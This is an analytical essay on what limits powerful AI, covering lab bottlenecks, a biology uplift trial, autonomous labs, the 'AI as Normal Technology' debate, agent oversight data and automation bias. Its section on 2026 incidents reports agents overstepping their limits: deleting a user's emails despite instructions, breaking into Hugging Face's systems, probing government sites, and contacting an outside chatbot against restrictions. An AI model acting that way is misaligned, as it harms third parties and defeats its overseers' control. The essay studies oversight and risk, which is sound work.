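Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), tried to list what would hold back even an extremely intelligent system. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. It runs in millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks five things would still limit it:

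- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments can't start until the last one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Amodei isn't sure that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
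- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system than people and computers can today.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trials, habits and governments slow down many things that would otherwise work.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Missing data roughly corresponds to the information limit, and the item about people to the permission limit. But Amodei assumes that a well-behaved AI would respect human constraints voluntarily, and he leaves AI that wouldn't to discussions of risk. Laws and approvals limit that kind of AI only if somebody can enforce them.

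Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on animals. He rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that a shortage of data would make its extra intelligence nearly worthless.

Amodei's main evidence is the history of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. Amodei concludes that such discoveries depend heavily on ingenuity, and thinks they could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The example is weaker than it looks, because biologists spent part of those 25 years doing the experiments that showed what CRISPR does for bacteria. CRISPR is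 also easy to pick out in hindsight, but in 1990 it was one of many oddities in bacterial DNA, most of which have not led to a revolution in medicine.

### How many tests a better reasoner needs

Timothy B. Lee wrote in the comments under his article at Understanding AI that a million AIs thinking 100 times as fast as people could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but somebody would still have to build and test it. Nobody can simulate a launch atom by atom, so every simulation relies on simplifying assumptions, and engineers check those assumptions by comparing the simulation with a physical test. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specification.

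Suppose that designing a rocket takes three years and testing it takes two. With design 100 times as fast, the project takes:

3/100 + 2 ≈ 2.03 years

Thinking a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about two and a half times as fast, and infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that.

One reader replied that the amount of testing isn't fixed. Engineers have already recorded a huge number of tests and simulations, and an AI could use all of them. People also build skyscrapers with new designs without first testing full prototypes. If enough data and planning can reduce the number of tests to one, the reader saw no reason why they couldn't reduce it to zero. Even if they couldn't, a dangerous system would only need to finish its tests before people could respond. If the AI in the example needs a quarter of the tests, the project takes about six months.

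Architects can build a skyscraper without a prototype because engineers have spent well over a century loading steel and concrete until they broke. A rocket engine made of a new alloy has no such history. Still, the reader is right that better simulations reduce the number of tests needed, as Lee himself accepted.

A simple puzzle shows how much reasoning can save. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 substances has some effect on cells, and that every test takes a week:

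| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Test one substance at a time | About 10 years on average |
| Test half the remaining substances together, and keep the half that works | 10 weeks |
| Test every substance separately at the same time | 1 week |

The second method needs only a better plan, assuming the substances don't interfere with each other. The third needs a bigger laboratory. Getting the answer takes at least a week with any plan or laboratory, because the cells take that long to respond.

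Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a trial in which two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets. People chose the targets and wrote the first prompt, then gave little further help. Over 20% of the designs worked in the laboratory. At a 20% success rate, ten tests give an 89% chance of at least one success, while a 1% rate would require about 220 tests for the same chance. However, success varied from 90% on some targets to 0% on others. Better design therefore saved a lot of testing on some targets and none on others, and it took laboratory tests to find out which.

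### Novices with and without AI

An AI that can't do an experiment itself can tell a person how to do it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

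The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked without human guidance on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what each task had to achieve, but not how. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety classifiers turned off.

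The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is almost no evidence about which group was better off. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

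The separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 26%. They ran this analysis because so few people had finished, so it is less reliable than one planned in advance.

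One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, which people have but can't fully put into words, such as how healthy cells look. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show things that a written answer can't. The results on particular tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells was expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, and AI helped most with this task. The AI group struggled more with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

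A DNA sequence is a string of letters, so text can convey it. Bad advice was therefore part of what held these novices back, and a better model could fix that without any new way of conveying manual skill. The novices were also poorly equipped to notice the mistakes. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

The trial measured how much AI helps novices who already have the internet, not everything a novice can learn from records. It is also out of date, because its models are now several generations old. It began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. No one seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier AI could do. The results are even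 less informative about a system that directs an experienced technician, who already has the skills these novices lacked.

### A disputed discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) describes a case in which AI agents did the searching and experienced biologists did the laboratory work. It says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

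The enzymes are reverse transcriptases, which read RNA and make matching DNA. They come from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call them array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, because a long row of repeated DNA lies next to each enzyme's gene. CRISPR also has a row of repeats, which is how biologists first noticed it.

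According to *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), Anthropic told about 950 agents to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. In 21 hours, the agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes and narrowed them to about 3,500 candidates, then to 20. One agent noticed repeated sequences while reading raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them, and searched the scientific literature for earlier descriptions of them.

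Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments indicate that the repeats produce a set of short RNAs. Nobody knows what ARTs do for the virus, and Anthropic hasn't shown that they can edit genes.

A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had studied these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim. In *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, he told Zimmer that he first came across them in 2022 and that his group had identified the RNA repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. The group hadn't published this work, but for the past three years they had regularly used Claude for tasks such as writing code and drafting manuscripts. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes.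 His group had also analysed the 2022 experiment on infected bacteria that Anthropic's agents later used as evidence.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic took his work. He now thinks it's more likely that Anthropic's scientists brought more knowledge and direction to the search than the announcement suggests.

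Some of the information was already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 study had described one of the enzymes and the stretch of DNA beside it. Anthropic claims to be the first to recognize that this stretch consists of repeats, and that the repeats, the enzyme and a neighbouring gene form one system. Zimmer also reports that a company Mestre had advised filed a patent application in 2023 covering many reverse transcriptases, including these. Patent offices usually publish applications about 18 months after filing, so Claude could have learned about the enzymes from the application without seeing any of Mestre's conversations.

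Information about ARTs could therefore have reached the agents in several ways, and different evidence would reveal each of them:

| Possible source | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Mestre's drafts and conversations | A search of Claude's training data for his text, and a test of whether Claude knows his unpublished details when it has no search tool |
| The 2021 study, the patent or other public documents | A search of the training data for those documents, and logs of what the agents looked up |
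| Anthropic's biologists | The full prompts, and a record of who chose which candidates to pursue |
| The DNA sequences | Repeat searches with neutral prompts, using a model trained before Mestre shared his work |

An older model might also miss the repeats just because it is less capable. Anthropic could avoid this problem by hiding invented systems, with their own odd patterns, in a copy of the database. If the agents found those too, that would show they can find such patterns without help, but it wouldn't prove that they had found ARTs that way.

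Yoon and colleagues report that transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats directly from the DNA, and that particular signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that Claude can see the pattern, but weaker evidence about why it thought the pattern was worth pursuing, because those signals would presumably respond to the repeats whether or not the model had read about them before.

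The overlap with Mestre's work isn't decisive either. Two groups studying the RNA of jumbo phages might use the same experiment, especially if few others exist. A shared mistake would be much stronger evidence of copying. Mapmakers used to put invented streets on their maps for this reason, because a rival who had surveyed the town independently wouldn't include them.

Even if Anthropic's claims are all correct, Claude made the discovery from existing records. People had collected the samples, sequenced the DNA and infected the bacteria in 2022, and Claude noticed something that those records implied. This counts against the view that AI can know only what people have already worked out. But none of the databases that the agents searched shows what ARTs do, and Anthropic's biologists are trying to find out in the lab.

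### Laboratories that a model can direct

In some laboratories, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalized Platform for Artificial Intelligence-Powered Autonomous Enzyme Engineering*, built a system of this kind to improve enzymes. It works in a loop:

1. People supply the enzyme's sequence and a way of measuring how well it does its job.
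2. AI models propose altered versions of the enzyme.
3. Robots make these versions and measure them.
4. The measurements go back to a model, which uses them to choose the next versions.

The system improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks. One became 16 times as active in a reaction the researchers wanted, and the other became 26 times as active at neutral pH. The robots made and tested fewer than 500 versions of each. An enzyme with 300 building blocks has about 16 million versions that differ from the original in exactly two places, so the robots could try only a tiny fraction of them. The models had to pick promising versions to test, and the results of each round helped them pick the next ones.

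People chose the enzymes, decided what counted as an improvement, and built the laboratory. Singh and colleagues say the platform eliminates the need for human intervention, judgement and expertise, but that is true, at most, of the work inside the loop.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger trial in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the data to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the companies tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by about 40%. People still loaded the reagents and improved the laboratory procedures. The trial involved one protein, which was easy to measure, so it doesn't show that the same method would work where success is hard to measure.

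A laboratory like this loosens both limits. When it carries out a model's request, the model affects physical material, which it couldn't do by writing text alone. The resulting measurement is information that no person had, and the model can use it to decide what to request next. Removing documents from the pretraining data doesn't prevent this, although it may make the model's first guesses worse. In information theory terms, each experiment is a new observation of the world, so the upper bound set by the original data no longer applies.

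A laboratory doesn't need robots if people will carry out the model's instructions. Clinical Laboratory International describes Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Some of Robin's agents search the literature, and another interprets laboratory results and proposes follow-up experiments. Amodei expects AI both to control robots and to tell people which experiments to run, as a senior scientist does with graduate students.

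The robots in these laboratories are still limited to the materials and machines they have, and they handle routine work much better than improvisation. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London quoted by Scripps News, thinks robots aren't close to doing the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Anthropic's laboratory is studying whether AI can control robots with little human involvement.

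Since every physical experiment goes through the laboratory, its owner is well placed to check what a model is doing. But checking gets harder as the loop gets faster. A scientist could look over 500 enzymes in a month. Checking 36,000 mixtures at one minute each would take 600 hours, so the owner of a laboratory testing that many would have to approve whole batches or let another program check them.

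## How much people let deployed AI systems do, and when systems went further

Anyone who deploys an AI system faces the laboratory owner's choice between checking each step and letting the system work unchecked. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to stay cautious wherever mistakes would be serious. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the strongest case for the permission limit, although it doesn't use the term.

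### Why a more capable system may not be more powerful

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, which is nearly the same as reach. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they deny that it must also become more powerful. They say that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume a very capable system will become powerful, and so focus on keeping it from acting against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep it from becoming that powerful.

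*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages between a discovery in AI and its effects on the world. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change to make use of them. In a talk with the same title, Narayanan gave examples of the first three: language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals using it to make simple apps are early adoption. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump at the first stage doesn't have to cause one at the last.

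Part of the evidence is historical. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned the whole factory around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

The rest comes from decisions with serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor had compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and safety seems to be a major reason. Epic, a hospital software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed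 antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the sepsis yet.

Caution can slow a system's learning as well as its use, as it did with self-driving cars. Like AlphaZero, the cars improve by acting, collecting data and acting again. AlphaZero needed hours of this, while the cars needed more than two decades, because nobody could safely put many more of them on the road until the previous version had proved reliable.

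Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same caution to protect people from a system with dangerous goals, because an AI would have to prove reliable at unimportant tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally and ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its maker would redesign it.

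Narayanan and Kapoor's best commercial evidence is again about cars. Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they also point out that social media companies arguably neglected safety in their recommendation algorithms and prospered anyway, partly because it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused a particular harm. Companies seem to limit what AI does mainly where its failures are easy to see and trace back to the company.

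Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend having a person approve everything an AI does, because they think this would usually remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person would end up approving without looking or a less careful competitor would win. They prefer measures from ordinary engineering and computer security, such as monitoring, automatic shutdown when something passes a safe threshold, and actions that people can undo. They also recommend the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. For example, an agent that sorts invoices would get an account that can open the invoice folder but not the payroll.

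In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They added that the limits should be outside it, which makes their view a recommendation as well as a prediction. In this form, the permission limit would fail if people stopped maintaining it.

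### Objections from people who expect AI to spread faster

Scott Alexander, a doctor and writer, answered Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to transform the world within years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the pair looked only at the most conservative users, although the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool holds meetings, pays millions and trains its staff, while a doctor can get a second opinion from a chatbot by typing in the case. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this fits what he sees among his colleagues.

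Narayanan and Kapoor replied that figures like this mix serious uses with trivial ones. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey used AI, but that included having it transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor think a second opinion is a sensible use, because even an unreliable AI can help catch errors.

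The two figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed what a doctor did. But Alexander's point about hospitals matters whichever figure is right. Individual doctors brought AI into diagnosis one at a time, often without anyone else knowing, and the hospital never made a decision to allow it.

Alexander also objects to measuring adoption by time, because a single short session can matter a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Alexander's example is the American tariffs of April 2025, which resembled what four popular chatbots recommended when asked how to calculate tariffs. The government denied using AI, and the resemblance is weak evidence that it did, since the chatbots and the officials may both have picked the most obvious formula.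 Even so, Alexander is right that hours of use are a poor measure of AI's influence on quick decisions.

A third disagreement is about whose adoption of AI matters. Most of the economy could adopt AI slowly without affecting Alexander's forecast much, because he cares mainly about AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and can use them to build better ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* traces much of the dispute to whether the decisive progress happens in relative isolation inside a laboratory, as Alexander's side holds, or comes from a long exchange between research and everyday use.

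Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a model which improves itself would still meet the same obstacles outside the laboratory. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. They also leave out military AI, which they say needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but the military is one of the three users Alexander worries about most.

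Alexander doubts that the speed limits on learning are fixed, either. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades self-driving cars took must partly reflect how inefficiently they learned from data. The comparison leaves out the 16 years the teenager has already spent moving around, watching traffic and learning what a ball rolling into the road means. Still, the number of miles a system needs depends on how well it learns, so the limit Narayanan and Kapoor describe is only partly outside the system.

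An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, is mostly sympathetic to the essay but adds that software can reject a company's qualified women and minority applicants all at once. Employers used to reject them one at a time, and somebody had to make each decision. This matters to the permission limit because people usually permit a type of decision without limiting how many the system can make. A manager who lets an AI screen applications has handed over one small domain, but the same error could then affect every applicant to the company.

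The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* points out that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decision-making of someone like Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. If that happened, people would no longer be running Apple, even though its board had allowed everything the AI did.

One prediction in the essay already looks doubtful. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI wouldn't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction, because people give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had made about an earlier experiment.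 But the prediction was part of their reason for thinking that AI would be easy to control, and a system that is good at persuading people to donate money may also be good at persuading them to give it access.

### Slow adoption outside the laboratories and fast adoption inside them

The figures for 2026 partly support both sides. The broadest measure comes from a US Census Bureau survey question for firms, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) covers companies' use of agents. Anthropic has published two measures of its own work, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and a September post on measuring the pace of AI development.

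| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI (Census Bureau) | 18% | 22% in July 2026, eight months later |
| Firms with revenue over $1 billion that are scaling up agents (McKinsey) | 27% | 40%, a year later |
| Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote (Anthropic) | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" (Anthropic) | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

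Nearly four in five American firms still weren't using AI. McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit had stayed at 37%, even as agents spread. Both figures are about what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Alexander would expect something like the change inside Anthropic, where the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

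Anthropic's figures need more caution than the others, because the company reported them about itself and benefits commercially if people believe that Claude can do this much. It says that it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led, and that Claude worked under human supervision. The share of code Claude wrote is easier to count, but it is a poor measure of who controls the work. An engineer who writes none of the code may still make all the important decisions by choosing what to build, reading the result and rejecting half of it, but the share could be the same if the engineer accepted everything Claude wrote.

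### What the records of agents show

Logs of what agents do can come closer to measuring control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from the company's programming agent, Claude Code, and its public programming interface (API), which thousands of businesses use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API it could only look at tool calls one at a time. It drew a random sample of 998,481 of these calls.

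Claude Code starts out asking the user to approve each action, but users can tell it to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, it was over 40%. Users can also interrupt the agent while it works. They did so in 5% of turns when they had around 10 sessions behind them, and in about 9% when they had much more experience. (A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it stops.)

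Anthropic concludes that people learn to supervise agents differently with experience. Beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it resembles how people manage a new employee. But nobody interrupted about 91% of the experienced users' turns, and the logs don't show whether those users were following the agent's work.

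People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical information or correct it (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons also suggest that people weren't mainly guarding against dangerous actions.

Nor do the figures prove that individual users became more trusting. The people who reach 750 sessions are the ones who didn't give up on the product. Suppose that 20% of new users always approve automatically, the rest never do, and nobody ever changes. If the first group is three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, its share by then will be:

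(0.2 × 3) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) ≈ 43%

That would reproduce Anthropic's result even if no one had learned to trust the agent. Some people surely did change their settings, but only a study that follows the same users over time could show how many.

Turn length is a better indicator of how far people let an agent go. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The increase was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during that time. If people were just using whatever ability the models had, turn length should have jumped with each release.

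Anthropic takes this as a sign that its models could handle more independence than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because a model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person hours. If Anthropic is right, permission limited most users in early 2026 more than capability did, and people could greatly extend what agents do just by changing a setting, without waiting for a better model.

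Some of the restraint comes from the model. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 12% of its stops were requests for passwords or other access, and 11% were requests for approval. These habits are useful, but Anthropic trained them into the model, so they aren't the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A different model with the same tools might not have them.

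On the public API, Anthropic found signs of at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, in 80% of tool calls, and signs of human involvement in 73%. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

These figures have large gaps. They cover one company's models, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test. Claude classified the data, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower. But a customer might review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests with nothing real at stake.

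A log also records what an agent did but not what else its account could have opened, so it can't measure technical reach. If an agent sorts invoices for a year and never opens the payroll, its log is the same whether or not it had access to the payroll.

A later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, reported that users now spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Few people could closely watch every action for that long.

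### Whether approval is still a decision

A person can have the final say over an AI system formally, because nothing happens until they approve it, or effectively, because they would refuse if the system were wrong. Organisations usually record only whether someone approved.

Careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same approval rate. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and stops all the harm. A reviewer who approves everything without reading has a rate of 100% and stops none. To tell the two apart, someone has to know which actions were harmful, and the easiest way is to plant some known harmful actions among the proposals.

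Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

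Expertise helps, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. The radiologists chose the correct rating this often:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
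|---|---|---|
| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

All of these radiologists had formal control over the rating. When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups looked equally good, so a hospital that checked only those cases could not have told who was exercising judgement. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong.

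This was a small study of a difficult visual judgement, and the percentages won't carry over to programming, where a reviewer can often run the code to see if it works. But speed makes programming agents harder to supervise. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour, and no one can think carefully about each of them.

A July 2026 study by He and colleagues looked at 802 developers whose output doubled. Output counts only the work that got through, so it could double with very different amounts of human judgement. If the developers spent as many hours checking as before, each piece of work got half as much attention. If they checked for twice as long, or automatic tests caught the errors, the quality of the work may not have fallen. A better way to measure effective judgement would be to compare the share of known errors that reviewers catch before and after they start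 using agents. This is worth measuring because companies compete, and a company that reads everything its agents produce will be slower than one that doesn't.

Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells the agents that such rules would slow down, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't sell agents, reached the same view, and the experiments support it. If a law measured human oversight by counting approvals, a reviewer could comply by clicking without reading. Monitoring works for actions that can be reversed, such as writing a paragraph, but it can fail for actions such as sending an email, which the person watching has to notice in time to stop.

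### Agents that did what nobody had authorised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, described an agent that she had told to confirm before acting. According to TMTPost (2026), it deleted more than 200 of her emails anyway, and she had to rush back to her computer to stop it. Her instruction limited what the agent was authorised to do, but its account could still delete email. If the account had been able to read messages but not delete them, she would not have lost any emails even if the agent had misunderstood her.

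Yue noticed while it was happening, and only her own emails were at stake. Later that year agents went beyond their authorisation into systems that belonged to other people:

- **Hugging Face.** Agents that OpenAI was testing got into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July; Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.
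- **Misconfigured tests.** Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.
- **Government websites.** The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer, and a Medicare portal was among the places where agents exceeded their authorisation that year.
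- **An outside chatbot.** On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training contacted a chatbot outside the company despite restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that training run, the Press Trust of India reported.

These cases refute the claim that AI agents do only what people authorise. Agents may still be limited to what people make technically possible, since each one used connections and computers that people had built. But that limit offers little reassurance when nobody had worked out in advance what those connections would allow, and the companies were wrong about what their agents could do even though they knew what they had told them to do.

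In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI hadn't authorised its agents to enter another company's systems, and Hugging Face hadn't authorised anyone's agents to enter its own. How far the agents could go depended on barriers at both companies, and neither company controlled all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it.

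These incidents weaken one part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote in their guide that the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. They expected a system to show its faults in unimportant settings before anyone gave it access to important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test, which was supposed to be the unimportant setting. A test is safe only if it is isolated from the outside world, which is harder to be sure of when the agent is capable.

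The incident fits another part of their argument better, that the main defences against AI should be ordinary ones such as stronger infrastructure and better computer security. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it then replaced the affected credentials, tightened the controls on its computing clusters and improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The attack began on a Saturday, and the change to the alerts suggests that warnings had been slower to reach people before.

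The companies also took some permissions back, much as one would expect from the paperclip example. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So a developer can tighten the limit quickly once it knows there is a problem, but OpenAI did so only after agents had reached systems outside the company.

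Nobody can calculate from these cases how often agents exceed their authorisation. AI companies run a huge number of tests and don't publish the total, which makes the known cases look more common than they are. But the public knows mostly about cases that a company chose to disclose. Platformer points out that OpenAI wasn't required to publish as much as it did about the attack, or to let outside researchers examine it. Another company might not have disclosed such an attack, or might never have discovered it.

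How quickly people notice that a system has gone further than they allowed matters as much as how often it happens. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* says the institute's 2025 exercises had already shown that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI systems could do. After the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents were the likely cause. During that week, Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and it didn't yet know that it needed to.

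## Scenario studies of what a catastrophe would require people to hand over

The incidents of 2026 did limited damage, so they are a poor guide to what an AI system would need to cause a catastrophe. To find out, researchers have to imagine the catastrophe and work backwards. Their studies matter for the permission limit because, if a catastrophe requires weapons, factories or power stations, people might prevent it by keeping AI away from them.

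Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, judged today's systems incapable of making humanity lose control. To do that, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The review came out in February, so it doesn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face.

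### RAND's search for a way AI could kill everyone

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the RAND physical scientist who proposed the project, worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They counted only the death of every human being as extinction, and asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether it would try.

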